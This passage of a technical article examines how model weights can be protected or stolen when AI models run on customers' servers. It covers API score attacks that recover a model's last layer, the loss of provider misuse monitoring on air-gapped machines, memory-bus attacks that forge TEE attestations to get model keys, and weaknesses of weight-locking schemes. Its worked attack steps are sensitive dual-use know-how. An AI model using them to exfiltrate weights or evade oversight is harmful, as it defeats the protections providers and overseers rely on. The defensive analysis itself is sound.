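The scores for C are the scores for B minus those for A, and the scores for D are the scores for A plus those for B. Any further prompt would also give some combination of the scores for A and B. The table of scores therefore has only two independent rows, which means its rank is 2, whereas four lists of four arbitrary numbers would normally all be independent. The customer can conclude that the hidden width is 2.

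On a real model, the attacker collects more score vectors than the largest plausible hidden width and calculates their rank. Rounding errors blur the result slightly, so the attacker counts only the independent directions in which the vectors vary by more than a tiny amount. Many services return log probabilities instead of raw scores, but the two differ only by one constant per prompt, which can add at most one to the rank.

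The customer can also use the same data to recover W, except for an unknown change of coordinates. In the toy model, doubling the first column of W and halving the first number of every hidden state leaves every score unchanged, so the customer can't tell the two versions apart. It can still find a matrix that works equally well.

Carlini and colleagues recovered the whole last layer, in this sense, of two small OpenAI models, Ada and Babbage, for under $20, and found hidden widths of 1,024 and 2,048. They also found the exact width of GPT-3.5 Turbo, but did not publish it, and estimated that recovering that model's last layer would cost less than $2,000. OpenAI's service showed only the few most likely tokens for each answer, but it let customers raise the score of any token they chose. The researchers raised the score of each token in turn until it appeared, then subtracted the amount they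 had added from the score shown.

The researchers told the affected companies before publishing, and OpenAI and Google changed their services. OpenAI stopped customers' adjustments from affecting the probabilities it reports, which blocked the cheapest form of the attack. It did not report probabilities for its first reasoning models, released later in 2024.

The attack exposes only a small fraction of a model's weights. In Llama 3 70B, an open model with a vocabulary of 128,256 and a hidden width of 8,192, the last layer has about 1.05 billion weights, or 1.5 percent of the total. The researchers knew of no practical way to extend the method to earlier layers of a large model. Still, knowing the hidden width helps a competitor estimate a model's size, which many providers keep secret.

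An on-premises server has the same weakness if its software reports scores. Google can avoid this by leaving scores out of the approved software, and attestation would then show whether anyone had put them back. Even without scores, a product that runs on a single server reveals an upper limit on the model's size. A server with eight B200 GPUs, each with 183 gigabytes of memory, has about 1.46 terabytes in total, so it can hold a model of at most about 1.4 trillion parameters at one byte per parameter.

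### Running without the provider's monitoring

A provider that runs its own service can watch for distillation, block accounts that ask for help with attacks, and learn how people get around its safeguards. It loses most of these abilities when the model runs on a disconnected server. Sambi says Google's on-premises software can log every request, but he presents this as a way to help customers who have to prove compliance. On an air-gapped machine, the logs stay with the customer unless it agrees to hand them over.

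Anthropic has a similar problem in an AI Factory, although AWS operates the machines there. Amazon's promise that model providers can't see customers' content attracts the bank, but it also means that Anthropic can't check prompts for misuse, and so loses the evidence it used to find the distillation campaigns. AWS has promised to keep its own staff from seeing the content as well.

The provider may still get a count of the tokens used. Cirrascale offers billing per token, which requires somebody to measure usage, and AWS presumably has to measure it too. If a bank's 500 employees suddenly generated millions of long answers, the monthly total would be unusually high. But the total doesn't show what the answers contained, and a patient customer could avoid a spike by spreading its requests over a year. With a flat fee per server, the supplier doesn't need the count for billing and may not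 collect it.

The provider also reacts more slowly to a newly discovered flaw. In June 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to block foreign nationals from its two latest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, after learning of a way around one of their safeguards. TechCentral's *Amazon CEO flagged Anthropic AI risks to Washington* reported that Anthropic said it would disable both models worldwide. It could do this because the models ran on servers that Anthropic or its cloud partners controlled. AWS could probably shut off a model in an AI Factory too. To shut off Gemini on an air-gapped server, Google would have to persuade the customer to do it or, if the software uses expiring permissions, wait for one to expire. A flaw in the safeguards would also remain until the customer connected the server or received a replacement.

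On the other hand, the provider knows who these customers are. The campaigns Anthropic described relied on false identities, whereas a bank that signs a contract for a dedicated server is identifiable, has assets and answers to a regulator, so it is less likely to attempt distillation deliberately. This offers less protection against an employee acting alone or an outsider with a stolen login, and the bank's own security staff would have to notice either one. The provider could require customers by contract to keep complete logs and let an auditor read them on site, but an audit might find a distillation campaign months after it ended, when the student model was already in use elsewhere.

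## The TEE.fail attack and physical access to the hardware

In NVIDIA's design, the key broker releases a model's key to a machine that presents a valid attestation, so the weights are safe only if an unprotected machine can't present one. In *TEE.fail* (October 2025), Chuang, Seto and colleagues from Georgia Tech, Purdue University and the company Synkhronix forged valid attestations with a key they had taken from an Intel server. They got the key by watching the traffic between the processor and its memory, using equipment that cost under $1,000.

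### What equal ciphertexts reveal

Intel's and AMD's server processors encrypt whatever a confidential virtual machine writes to main memory. Someone who taps the memory bus, the connection between the processor and the memory modules, sees only ciphertext. But the encryption is deterministic, so writing the same value to the same address always produces the same ciphertext until the encryption key changes.

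Suppose a program repeatedly writes one of four values to the same address. The observer first watches a step in which the order of the values is public, and records the ciphertext of each.

| Value written | Ciphertext on the bus |
|---|---|
| 0 | 9C |
| 1 | 41 |
| 2 | E7 |
| 3 | 2A |

Later the program writes three secret values, and the bus carries E7, 41, 41. The observer looks these up in the table and reads 2, 1, 1, without learning the encryption key. If the encryption also mixed in a number that changed with every write, the two 1s would appear on the bus as different values and the table would be useless.

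For each signature, the signing program picks a new secret number, k, and processes it a few bits at a time. At each step, it uses those bits to choose an entry from a small table and copies that entry into memory. Chuang and colleagues matched the ciphertexts of these copies to the table entries to recover k piece by piece. For example, if each piece is a number from 0 to 3, the sequence 2, 1, 1 gives k = 2 × 16 + 1 × 4 + 1 = 37.

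In ECDSA, the signature scheme behind Intel's attestations, anyone who learns k can calculate the private key, d. The signature consists of two public numbers, r and s, and h is the hash of the message:

s = (h + r × d) / k, and therefore d = (s × k − h) / r

If r = 10, s = 2, h = 4 and k = 37, then d = (2 × 37 − 4) / 10 = 7. Real signatures use remainders after division by a very large prime, but the algebra is the same. The researchers needed to observe only one signature to get Intel's key.

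The TEE.fail attack also required control of the server's operating system, to steer the relevant data to the monitored memory module. An outsider would find that control difficult to get, but the server's owner already has it.

### What the researchers obtained

Both of Intel's TEEs, SGX and TDX, rely on a signing key that a small Intel program keeps in protected main memory. Chuang and colleagues extracted this key from a server with the status "UpToDate", Intel's rating for a machine with every security update. They used it to approve their own signing keys, which let them sign any attestation they liked. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, an essay by an engineer at the blockchain company Ritual, reports that the attack takes about 15 minutes and that one of the forged attestations passed as UpToDate even though it contained nonsensical measurements.

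The result on AMD's Zen 5 server processors was narrower. The researchers extracted signing keys from OpenSSL, the cryptography library, while it ran inside a confidential virtual machine, but they did not report extracting AMD's own attestation key. AMD had added the Ciphertext Hiding feature to stop the host's software from reading encrypted memory, but it does not stop someone from monitoring the memory bus.

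The TEE.fail researchers passed NVIDIA's attestation check without breaking its GPUs. They presented a genuine attestation from a GPU in another computer as their own, together with a forged one from an Intel processor. They then ran GPU workloads, including the front end of a language model, without any TEE protection. This worked because trust in the rest of the machine depends on the main processor's attestation. *C8s* (2026), a design for confidential computing on Kubernetes, calls the processor the "attestation trust anchor".

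Chuang and colleagues bought their equipment for monitoring a memory bus second-hand. Earlier research had estimated the cost of such equipment at around $170,000, so the attack had seemed to require a well-funded laboratory. The Hacker News, a security news site, reported no evidence that anyone had used the attack outside research.

Two similar attacks had been published a few weeks earlier. WireTap, from the same two universities, extracted an SGX attestation key by monitoring the memory bus. Battering RAM interfered with memory addresses to replay old ciphertext where it didn't belong. It used a module that cost under 50 euros, according to KU Leuven, the Belgian university where the team worked. Both attacks required DDR4, an older generation of server memory. On 22 October 2025, the test-equipment maker Keysight (2025) wrote that they did not directly apply to the newer DDR5 memory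 or to TDX. That was accurate, but TEE.fail, which works on both, became public six days later.

### From a forged attestation to the weights

Suppose a customer has received a provider's encrypted weights to run on its own servers. The customer extracts the signing key from one of its Intel machines, perhaps a spare that has never run the model. It then uses an ordinary computer to ask the broker for the model's key.

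The broker sends a nonce. The customer forges an attestation containing that nonce, the approved measurement, which it can copy from an honest launch, and its own public key. One of the customer's real NVIDIA GPUs supplies genuine evidence for the same nonce. Every signature is valid and every value is on the approved list, so the broker encrypts the model's key to the customer's public key. The customer decrypts the weights and can run them anywhere. The broker's log records a normal release, and revocation and expiring permissions have no effect because the provider's software never ran.

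Chuang and colleagues did not try this on a broker that guards model weights, but the WireTap researchers carried out much the same attack on Secret Network, a blockchain that keeps its contracts confidential inside SGX. They joined its test network with a forged attestation, and the network sent them the secret from which it derives its keys.

An attacker may not need to forge anything to get the model's key. In a separate test, Chuang and colleagues recovered a Secret Network node's private key directly from its enclave and used it to get the network's master key. A broker that follows Pattern Labs and Anthropic's advice encrypts the model's key to a temporary key made inside the virtual machine. An attacker watching the bus might recover that temporary key in the same way.

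Reading the weights themselves off the bus would be much harder. The processor encrypts memory in 16-byte blocks, each holding eight 16-bit weights, so a lookup table would need far too many entries. Less direct methods may still work. A timeline by Unmitigated Risk lists HyperTheft, a 2024 attack that extracted model weights by studying ciphertexts.

### How far one stolen key reaches

A stolen signing key works on any computer, because the forger needs only signing software. If a broker accepts any up-to-date Intel server, an attacker can use one key to fake any number of servers. The attacker can take the key from a server bought second-hand, without access to the hardware that a customer uses for the model. An outsider who had stolen the encrypted file and a customer's login could get the weights this way.

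However, the stolen key doesn't let the attacker impersonate a different chip, because Intel's certificate for the key identifies the processor it came from. Sakurai (2026), in *TEE Anchor*, points out that this remains true after the theft, so a verifier that checks the chip's identity against a list can reject a forgery signed with a key from a chip that isn't on it. Intel's keys also change with security updates, so if a provider requires the latest update, the attacker has to extract the key again.

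A provider that shares weights should keep such a list. This is easier for a provider than for a public blockchain, because the provider knows which servers each customer has bought. The list prevents an attacker from using a second-hand server, but it doesn't protect against a customer who extracts the key from a server on the list.

### "Out of scope"

Intel and AMD replied on 28 October 2025, the day the attack became public. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) confirmed that the work extended to its 4th and 5th generation Xeon and Xeon 6 processors, and repeated that Intel considers physical attacks of this type out of scope. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) said the company did not plan to provide mitigations because it also considers such attacks out of scope. Intel told the researchers that it could not fix the memory encryption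 in existing processors with an update.

The companies had been open about this limit. Intel traces its position to a 2021 publication, which said that its server memory encryption gives limited confidentiality and no protection against tampering or replay by someone with physical access. The reply is also reasonable for cloud computing, the main business these processors serve. The Ritual engineer's essay says Google's data centres have armed guards, biometric checks and six layers of physical access control, so an attacker would need inside help to attach anything to a server there. A cloud company that attacked its own customers' machines would have to involve several employees, any of whom could expose it.

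Guards and cameras don't protect a provider whose model is in the recipient's building, because they are under the recipient's control. The recipient can take a server offline for a weekend under the pretext of maintenance. It can also practice the attack on a spare machine to reduce the risk of damaging the server that holds the weights. Intel and AMD promise to protect the weights from the recipient's administrators, but they expressly exclude physical attacks by its technicians.

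A bank's management may have too much to lose to try this, but the provider also relies on every technician with access to the room. A rival or a foreign intelligence service could pay one of them very well for 15 minutes' work. The reply is stronger when the server is in a separate host's data centre, as Gemini can be with Cirrascale, because the customer would then need the host's help.

### Attacks published in 2026

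In September 2026, *DDRop*, a paper by a second team (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, 2026), described a device with $159 of parts that makes selected writes to DDR5 memory disappear. The processor then reads the old contents, which still decrypt correctly, and cannot detect that they are out of date. Earlier DDR5 equipment was bulky and had to slow the memory down, which somebody might notice. The new device works at full speed and takes minutes to install. Software controls the rest of the attack, so the attacker does not need to return.

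On Intel's TDX, the researchers switched another virtual machine into debug mode, which lets the host read its memory, and then restored the original settings so that its attestation looked unchanged. Each attempt had a 50 percent chance of success, and an attacker can try again. A model's plaintext weights pass through this memory on their way to the GPU, so a host that timed the attack well could probably collect them, although the researchers did not test this on a model.

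The researchers also started their own virtual machine and replaced its recorded measurement with that of an approved virtual machine. The processor then signed a false attestation with its genuine key. Checking the processor against a list of approved chips can't detect this forgery if the processor is on the list. The table compares the four attacks on memory.

| Attack | Made public | Memory | Method | Reported cost | Main result |
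|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WireTap | September 2025 | DDR4 | Watches traffic | Under $1,000 | SGX attestation key |
| Battering RAM | 2025 | DDR4 | Redirects addresses and replays old data | Under €50 | Secrets from SGX; false AMD attestations |
| TEE.fail | October 2025 | DDR5 | Watches traffic | Under $1,000 | Intel attestation key; secrets from AMD virtual machines |
| DDRop | September 2026 | DDR5 | Discards writes | $159 in parts | False TDX attestations; access to a TDX virtual machine's memory |

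SC Media's *DDRop attack bypasses Intel and AMD confidential computing defenses* reports that Intel and AMD again responded that physical access is outside their threat models, and that the attack had a more limited effect on AMD's processors.

Two attacks in 2026 broke AMD's protections without physical access. Tom's Hardware's *Researchers attack AMD's Infinity Fabric to bypass hardware security protections with 'Fabricked'* described an attack from ETH Zurich that let a malicious host read protected memory and forge attestations using software alone, with a 100 percent success rate. AMD's technology is supposed to withstand a malicious host, so AMD could not call the attack out of scope, and it issued firmware updates. XCA's *Mior* (2026) then achieved the same results with a related method. A recipient with its own servers has the access Mior needs, which Khandelwal describes in *New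 Mior and Skyfall Attacks Let Rogue Cloud Hosts Steal Secrets* as control of both the hypervisor and the BIOS, the firmware that starts the server.

*Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) describes an attack that may have more lasting consequences. It uses software to extract the root secret from which AMD's older EPYC Milan processors derive their attestation keys. A provider can protect against most software flaws by refusing machines with old firmware, but someone with a chip's root secret can probably also sign a false statement about its firmware. Refusing to approve Milan processors would therefore be safer.

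### Tying the processor to the GPU

In their 2026 draft standard, Kostal and colleagues call for proof that the processor and the GPUs belong together, which is one remedy for the borrowed GPU attestation in TEE.fail. The draft combines evidence from the processor and the GPUs into a single result, so one failed component should block the release of the key.

This would stop an uncompromised processor from being paired with somebody else's GPU. It is less useful if an attacker can forge the processor's statement, because the attacker can then name any GPU in it. Detecting this would require the GPU's signature to cover the identity of the processor it is connected to. The draft defines the format of the result but does not specify such a check.

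The draft applies only to Azure. It also assumes that GPUs don't share confidential data with each other over links such as NVLink, but a large model spread across eight GPUs has to do this. The field that reports whether all the components are bound together is optional and can contain "unknown". A broker that ignored this field would lose the main benefit.

### Proving where a machine is

An attestation does not include the hardware's location. In *Mind the Gap*, Rezabek and Passerat-Palmbach therefore propose "proof of cloud", cryptographic evidence that the hardware is in a known operator's facility. In Intel's version, Platform Ownership Endorsements, the operator signs a certificate containing the machine's identity number, and the verifier checks that the same number appears in the attestation. Resetting the machine to factory settings gives it a new number, so a thief cannot then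 use endorsements of the old one.

*Proof of Cloud* (2025) set out a more elaborate scheme, Data Center Execution Assurance, which adds evidence from a separate security chip and also lets the verifier check the hypervisor. Sakurai's TEE Anchor uses only ordinary certificates, so any organisation can vouch for Intel, AMD or Arm machines without the chip maker's involvement. TEE Anchor added about 5 milliseconds to an attestation, compared with 300 to 550 for reading the security chip. Either delay is negligible for a broker that checks a server once at startup.

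According to the Ritual engineer's essay, Azure's attestations include a Microsoft signature showing that the machine is in Azure. Google's did not when the essay was written, and the engineer could run Google's published firmware on a machine in a basement and get an attestation that looked the same as one from a Google data centre.

A machine's location can matter even when nobody has stolen a key. SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* describes research on connections that combine attestation with TLS, the encryption used for secure websites. An attacker could let a client verify a legitimate server and then divert the connection to another machine. The researchers tried seven ways of tying the attestation to the connection, and none prevented the attack. A broker that delivers model keys over such a connection could send one to the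 wrong machine.

All these schemes move trust from the chip maker to whoever signs the certificate. If the customer runs the data centre, the customer signs for itself, and the provider can't tell from the certificate whether anyone has opened the server. Sakurai excludes attackers with physical access to the organisation's own machines. Rezabek and Passerat-Palmbach acknowledge that a dishonest operator can take an endorsed machine out of the building, and that it will keep passing checks until the endorsement expires or somebody withdraws it. Measuring how fast the chip replies wouldn't help, because a workshop may be next door to the server room.

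Proof of location is useful to a provider that lets customers choose among independent hosts. If the machine is in the customer's own building, someone other than the customer must control access to it and sign the proof.

### Better encryption and sealed cases

The lasting fix is memory encryption that produces a different ciphertext for every write and detects old data. Intel's earlier SGX for desktop processors varied the ciphertext with each write, but it supported only 512 megabytes of protected memory. Intel dropped this feature from the server version, which supports up to a terabyte. Keeping track of writes takes space and time. If every 64 bytes of memory had an 8-byte counter, a terabyte would need 125 gigabytes of counters, and the processor would also have to protect them against replay.

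Intel's processors have an optional mode that checks the integrity of memory, which Intel recommends as extra protection. De Meulemeester and colleagues found that it prevents their debug attack but not the false measurement. Software can also disguise its secrets before writing them to memory, though the TEE.fail researchers expect this to add a lot of overhead. Better protection requires new processors, so existing servers will stay vulnerable.

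Until then, a provider can make the memory harder to reach. A tamper-evident case shows afterwards that somebody opened it, which may deter a customer who could lose a contract but doesn't recover stolen weights. A tamper-responsive case detects the opening and immediately erases the keys. The shutdown that Cirrascale's chief executive described for its Gemini server would be an example of this if a sensor on the case triggers it.

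AMD has begun to build such sensors into the chip package. TechRadar's *AMD is adding tamper-resistant hardware to its chips* describes a layer that covers the back of the chip, monitors for physical attack and prevents the chip from starting if somebody removes it. But these are specialised chips for defence and industrial equipment, and samples won't arrive until the second half of 2027. AMD also cautions that the chips are not tamper-proof, and a shield on the processor wouldn't cover the memory modules beside it.

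A sealed case protects only the server inside it, so the provider also needs the list of approved chips. The provider, or a supplier it trusts, could reset each server to factory settings, record its new identity and seal it in a tamper-responsive case before delivering it. The broker would refuse every other machine, including the customer's spares. To forge an attestation, the customer would have to defeat the case of a server on the list without triggering it, which should cost much more than the $159 of parts in DDRop. How much more is hard to say because it depends on the case, so a provider would want an independent laboratory to try to open one before it shipped a model that cost tens of millions of dollars to train.

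## Protecting weights without trusted hardware

TEE.fail and similar attacks succeed because the processor holds a secret that its owner can extract. Researchers have tried to depend less on the processor in two ways. Weight locking alters the weights with a secret key, so a stolen copy works badly without the key. Homomorphic encryption keeps numbers encrypted while a computer calculates with them.

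### Shuffling a network

A network with two inputs, three hidden units and one output shows how a lock can work. Each hidden unit multiplies the inputs by its incoming weights, adds the results, and replaces a negative total with zero. The output unit multiplies each hidden unit's value by that unit's outgoing weight and adds the results.

| Hidden unit | Incoming weights | Value for the input (2, 1) | Outgoing weight | Contribution to output |
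|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 2) | 4 | 3 | 12 |
| B | (2, −1) | 3 | −1 | −3 |
| C | (0, 1) | 1 | 2 | 2 |

The output is 12 − 3 + 2 = 11. The order of the units doesn't matter as long as each keeps its own outgoing weight. In the order C, A, B, the hidden values are 1, 4 and 3, the outgoing weights are 2, 3 and −1, and the output is still 2 + 12 − 3 = 11. But if the provider shuffles the incoming weights and leaves the outgoing weights in their old order (3, −1, 2), the output becomes 3 − 4 + 6 = 5.

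In matrix form, the network computes y = W₂ r(W₁x), where r replaces negative numbers with zero. If P is the matrix that reorders the units, its transpose Pᵀ puts them back, so

W₂ Pᵀ r(P W₁ x) = W₂ r(W₁ x)

A provider can therefore ship P W₁ and W₂ and keep P as the key. Without Pᵀ in the middle, the second layer receives its inputs in the wrong order. Three units have only six possible orders, but a layer with 4,096 units has about 10¹³⁰¹⁹, far too many to try.

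Locked weights have a practical advantage over an encrypted file because they are still ordinary numbers. An accelerator can multiply with them directly, and only the small correction needs the secret permutation. But if that correction happens in ordinary memory, an administrator can read the permutation there, just as they could read a decryption key.

### Removing or rescaling weights

AdaLoc, a scheme from *Re-Key-Free, Risky-Free* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2025), removes weights instead of shuffling them. It ranks the units in each layer by the total size of their weights and sets the weights of the top 5 percent to zero. The original values of those weights are the key, and their positions don't need protection because anyone with the file can see the zeros.

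Removing so few weights does so much damage because the losses compound from layer to layer. For a simplified network with L layers, the researchers calculated an upper limit on how much the output can vary. A network whose output hardly varies gives nearly the same answer to every input. Removing a fraction α of the weights in every layer, largest first, reduces the main part of the limit to at most (1 − α)^L of its earlier value, which is about 8 percent when α is 5 percent and the network has 50 layers.

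Without the key, the accuracy of the image classifier ResNet-152 on CIFAR-100, a test with 100 categories, fell from 88.88 to 1.02 percent, about the same as guessing. The accuracy of BERT, a language model, in sorting news stories into four subjects fell from 87.2 to 25.3 percent.

AdaLoc is designed for providers that update their models often. Later training changes only the weights in the key, so the provider can send a new key without changing the rest of the file. Wang and colleagues also retrained models locked with three earlier schemes on three new image tasks. Those models scored between 76 and 93 percent without any key, because the retraining had undone the lock.

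The researchers also tested an attacker who has the locked weights and up to 20 percent of the training data. Retraining recovered at most 28.3 percent accuracy on Fashion-MNIST, 26.6 percent on CIFAR-10 and 6.1 percent on CIFAR-100, while an authorised user got around 90 percent on all three. The attack was probably weak, because 20 percent of CIFAR-10 is 10,000 pictures, and a standard classifier trained from scratch on that many should score far higher than 26.6 percent. Wang and colleagues ran no new tests of distillation or pruning, and did not consider attackers who exploit knowledge of how AdaLoc chooses the key.

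AdaLoc still needs a small TEE to hold the missing weights. According to the paper, trusted applications have around 10 megabytes of secure memory, enough for 5 million weights at two bytes each, or 5 percent of a 100-million-parameter model. A key containing 5 percent of the weights of an 8-billion-parameter language model would take up 800 megabytes.

KeyObf, a scheme that needs no TEE, comes from Song, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Model Obfuscation and Controllable Authorization Scheme for Deep Learning*. It multiplies the weights of a layer by a secret factor, α, which scales everything the layer produces. A later layer has to multiply by 1/α to undo this. The provider splits the correction into two numbers:

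1/α = embedded factor × key factor

If α is 0.25, for example, the correction is 4, and the provider might split it into the factors 0.2 and 20. It builds 0.2 into the model and puts 20 in an encrypted credential for the user. To add another user, the provider only has to issue another credential. But every credential contains the same key factors, so one user who reads them from memory can unlock the model for everybody.

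Six image classifiers run with a valid credential averaged 71.38 percent accuracy on CIFAR-100, compared with 71.39 percent before the change, but they took 88 percent longer to run. Without a credential, the software refuses to run the model. If an attacker removes that check, the output is still useless because the correction is missing. A tool that inspects the model while it runs nevertheless extracted 48.9 percent of the weights.

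Song and colleagues also tried to find the key factors by trial and error, using 100 labelled pictures to judge each guess. With one factor for the whole model, a systematic search needed 53 guesses. With ten factors, a smarter search succeeded in all three trials within 2,000 guesses. With 352 factors, one for each output channel of the layers involved, the smarter search reached at most 2.9 percent accuracy.

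Those 352 factors are not fully independent, because all the channels at one position share the same α. Suppose two channels have embedded factors of 0.2 and 0.1, and the correction for both is 4. Their key factors must then be 20 and 40. An attacker who can read the embedded factors therefore has to guess only one number for each of the test model's ten positions, which is about as hard as the ten-factor search that succeeded every time. The guesses don't have to be exact, since the model kept at least 90 percent of its accuracy with every key factor up to about 3 percent too high or nearly 5 percent too low. Song and colleagues did not test this shortcut. The attacker would have to find the embedded factors in compiled software, which takes work but doesn't require any secret information.

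### Leaving the weights as they are

*LymphNode* (Pei, Liu and Liu, 2026) leaves the weights intact and disrupts the calculation. Its software adds fixed noise to selected channels inside the network and cancels the noise only if the input contains a hidden credential.

The credential is a pattern of 32 bits in the output of the network's first layer. At each of 32 chosen places, the software multiplies the value by 64, drops the fraction and checks whether the result is odd or even. A value of 1.30 gives 83, which is odd and counts as 1, while 1.29 gives 82, which counts as 0. An authorised user makes tiny changes to a picture until all 32 bits match the credential. An ordinary picture would match by chance about once in 4.3 billion times.

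When the noise covered 60 percent of the channels, ResNet-18 scored 94.5 percent on CIFAR-10 with the credential and 13.6 percent without it. When the noise covered only 20 percent, the model still scored 88.6 percent without a credential, so the provider has to choose the amount of noise carefully. The lock added about a millisecond to each answer.

Pei and colleagues tested several attacks. They trained a copy on 50,000 answers obtained without the credential, and it reached 15.28 percent accuracy, compared with 85.24 percent for a copy of the unprotected model. Attempts to forge credentials from 500 pairs of marked and unmarked pictures all failed. Retraining with a tenth of the training data worked better, recovering 52.46 percent accuracy.

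These results depend on the owner being unable to tamper with the software. Pei and colleagues acknowledge that someone with write access to the model's parameters could find the lock and bypass it. On a recipient's own server, the administrator has that access and can delete the step that adds the noise, which leaves the original model. LymphNode is better suited to a sealed device whose owner can only send it inputs. The method also doesn't transfer easily to language models, because the words in a prompt can't be changed by small numerical amounts.

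*CloakLM* hides where the weights are in a graphics processor's memory. Software normally stores a model in long continuous stretches, roughly in the order the model uses them, so someone who copies the raw memory can piece the model together. CloakLM scatters the weights across memory in 2-megabyte pages, and the serving software keeps a map of their locations. The weights' values don't change, so the model's accuracy doesn't either, and the researchers measured no slowdown between shuffles.

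The CloakLM paper tests its scheme by copying the memory and trying different orders of the pages until the model gives a known correct answer. Without CloakLM, this attack reconstructed 11 gigabytes of a Llama model in about eight hours, but with it, the attack could not reconstruct even 64 megabytes in that time. Those 64 megabytes fill 32 pages, which can be arranged in about 2.6 × 10³⁵ orders.

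The design's stated aim is "cost imposition, not secrecy". The design trusts the operating system of the machine that runs the model. It could help a provider that rents servers and worries about other tenants or someone tapping the connection to the GPU. It does not help against a recipient who runs the server, because that recipient can read the map.

| Scheme | What changes | Where the secret is | Result with the secret | Result without it | Hardware or software it relies on |
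|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdaLoc | 5% of weights become zero | Small TEE | 88.88% on CIFAR-100 | 1.02% | TEE |
| KeyObf | Secret factors scale the weights | User's credential | 71.38% on CIFAR-100 | No valid output | Users who don't share the key factors |
| LymphNode | Noise during the calculation | Input picture | 94.5% on CIFAR-10 | 13.6% | Software that the owner can't alter |
| CloakLM | Position in GPU memory | Map on the host machine | Normal operation | 64 MB not reconstructed in eight hours | Trusted host machine |

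The accuracy figures come from different models and tests, so they can't be used to rank the schemes. AdaLoc, KeyObf and LymphNode were tested only on classifiers, which choose from a fixed list of answers. Wang and colleagues warn that models that generate text may spread their abilities over more of their weights, so the choice of key might work less well.

### Attackers who know the base model

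Many companies build their models by fine-tuning public ones. Fine-tuning usually changes each weight only slightly, so an attacker can use the public model to help recover the protected weights.

Suppose the small network from the start of this section is public. A provider fine-tunes it, which changes unit A's incoming weights from (1, 2) to (1.1, 1.9). The provider then shuffles the units and multiplies A's weights by a secret factor of 5, so the shipped file contains the row (5.5, 9.5) in an unknown position. The attacker uses cosine similarity to compare this row's direction with that of each public row. A value of 1 means two rows point the same way, and 0 means they are at right angles.

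| Public row | Cosine similarity to (5.5, 9.5) |
|---|---|
| A: (1, 2) | 0.998 |
| B: (2, −1) | 0.06 |
| C: (0, 1) | 0.87 |

The row clearly belongs to A. It is 4.9 times as long as the public row, and this ratio is a good estimate of the secret factor. Dividing the row by 4.9 gives about (1.12, 1.94), close to the true weights, and a little retraining could correct the remaining error.

Matching is even easier in a real model, because a row has thousands of numbers and unrelated rows are nearly always close to perpendicular. For a layer with 4,096 units, the attacker needs about 17 million comparisons, which a graphics processor can do in seconds, so the enormous number of possible orders gives no protection.

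*Game of Arrows*, a paper presented at USENIX Security in 2025, used this idea to attack language models protected by keeping a small part of the model in a TEE and scrambling the rest. The attack recovered private weights because light scrambling, such as shuffling and scaling, left the directions of the rows recognisable. The paper also proposed stronger scrambling that changes the directions.

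The same weakness probably affects some of the newer schemes. KeyObf's scaling doesn't change a row's direction. CloakLM doesn't change the values at all, so an attacker could compare each page with every part of the public model and put the page where it fits best. A 60-gigabyte model has about 30,000 pages, so this would take under a billion comparisons. Neither paper tested such an attacker.

A provider that trained its model from scratch and has never published a related version is safer from matching, but it is still vulnerable to retraining. An attacker who retrains the model only needs weights that work, and these don't have to be the original values. Wang and colleagues cite an estimate that a supercomputer might need millions of years to work out the missing weights of a multi-layer network, but this doesn't rule out retraining. Retraining is worthwhile whenever it costs less than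 training a comparable model without the stolen file, and nobody has published a comparison of the two costs for these locks on a large language model.

### Splitting a model between a TEE and ordinary memory

Some designs work around the limits of a small TEE by keeping only the most sensitive layers in it and running the rest on an ordinary accelerator, where the hardware's owner can read them.

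According to Song and colleagues, *No Privacy Left Outside* (Zhang, Gong, Cai and colleagues, 2024) found such designs vulnerable to attackers who know the public pretrained model. The attacker copies the exposed layers, fills the gaps with the corresponding pretrained layers, and trains the result on the protected model's answers. This works because fine-tuning usually changes every layer, so the exposed layers contain part of what the provider wanted to hide.

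TEESlice, a response from the same line of research, divides the model before training instead of afterwards. The provider adds small private parts to a public model, trains only those parts, and puts them in the TEE. Everything in ordinary memory is already public, so copying it gives the attacker nothing new.

AdaLoc can have the same property if the provider starts from a public model and changes only the weights in the key. An attacker could fill in the zeros from the public model, but would recover only that model, and the provider's improvements would stay in the TEE. However, the score of 1.02 percent would no longer be a fair measure of what the attacker has, because a working public model is a much better starting point for retraining than a broken one.

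TEESlice suits a company that adapts an open model. It offers little to a developer that trained its whole model in private, because no part of that model is safe to expose.

Values that cross between the TEE and ordinary memory can also reveal the hidden weights. Suppose the TEE holds only unit A from the small network, with incoming weights a and b. The owner sees that the input (2, 1) produces 4 and the input (1, 1) produces 3. So

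2a + b = 4 and a + b = 3

which gives a = 1 and b = 2. A unit with 4,096 incoming weights needs 4,096 independent equations, but every token that passes through the layer can supply one, so a few long documents might be enough. To prevent this, the TEE has to disguise the values it sends out and undo the disguise when they come back, which takes time. And whoever extracts the TEE's secrets by tapping the machine's memory may be able to remove the disguise.

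### Computing on encrypted numbers

Homomorphic encryption allows a computer to calculate with encrypted numbers without decrypting them. When the owner of the key decrypts the result, it matches what the same calculation would give on the original numbers. The protection is mathematical, so it holds no matter who owns the computer or reads its memory.

A toy version with a secret key of 1,009 shows the principle. To encrypt a digit, add a random multiple of 10, called the noise, and a random multiple of 1,009:

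- 3 becomes 3 + 10 + 7 × 1,009 = 7,076
- 2 becomes 2 + 10 + 5 × 1,009 = 5,057

The key holder decrypts a number by dividing it by 1,009 and keeping the last digit of the remainder. A computer without the key can multiply the two encrypted numbers to get 35,783,332. Dividing this by 1,009 leaves a remainder of 156, and its last digit is 6, which is 3 × 2. Adding the encrypted numbers gives 12,133, which leaves a remainder of 25, and its last digit is 5, which is 3 + 2.

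This version would be easy to break, but it shows why real schemes are slow. The multiplication turned remainders of 13 and 12 into a remainder of 156. Multiplying by the encrypted 3 again raises it to 156 × 13 = 2,028, which is more than the key. The remainder wraps around to 10, so the last digit is 0 when it should be 8. Real schemes use much larger numbers to leave room for the noise. When the room runs out, they reduce the noise with a procedure called bootstrapping, which runs the decryption itself on encrypted data. Bootstrapping takes a lot of computation, and a language model needs long chains of multiplications.

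CryptoNets, the first system to run a neural network using homomorphic encryption, classified encrypted images in 2016. Song and colleagues say that homomorphic encryption takes several orders of magnitude more computation than ordinary inference and leaves the model's structure visible.

In the tests of CryptoTensors, a model with 32 billion parameters produced about 43 tokens per second. If encryption made that model a thousand times slower, each token would take about 23 seconds, and an answer of 1,000 tokens would take about six and a half hours.

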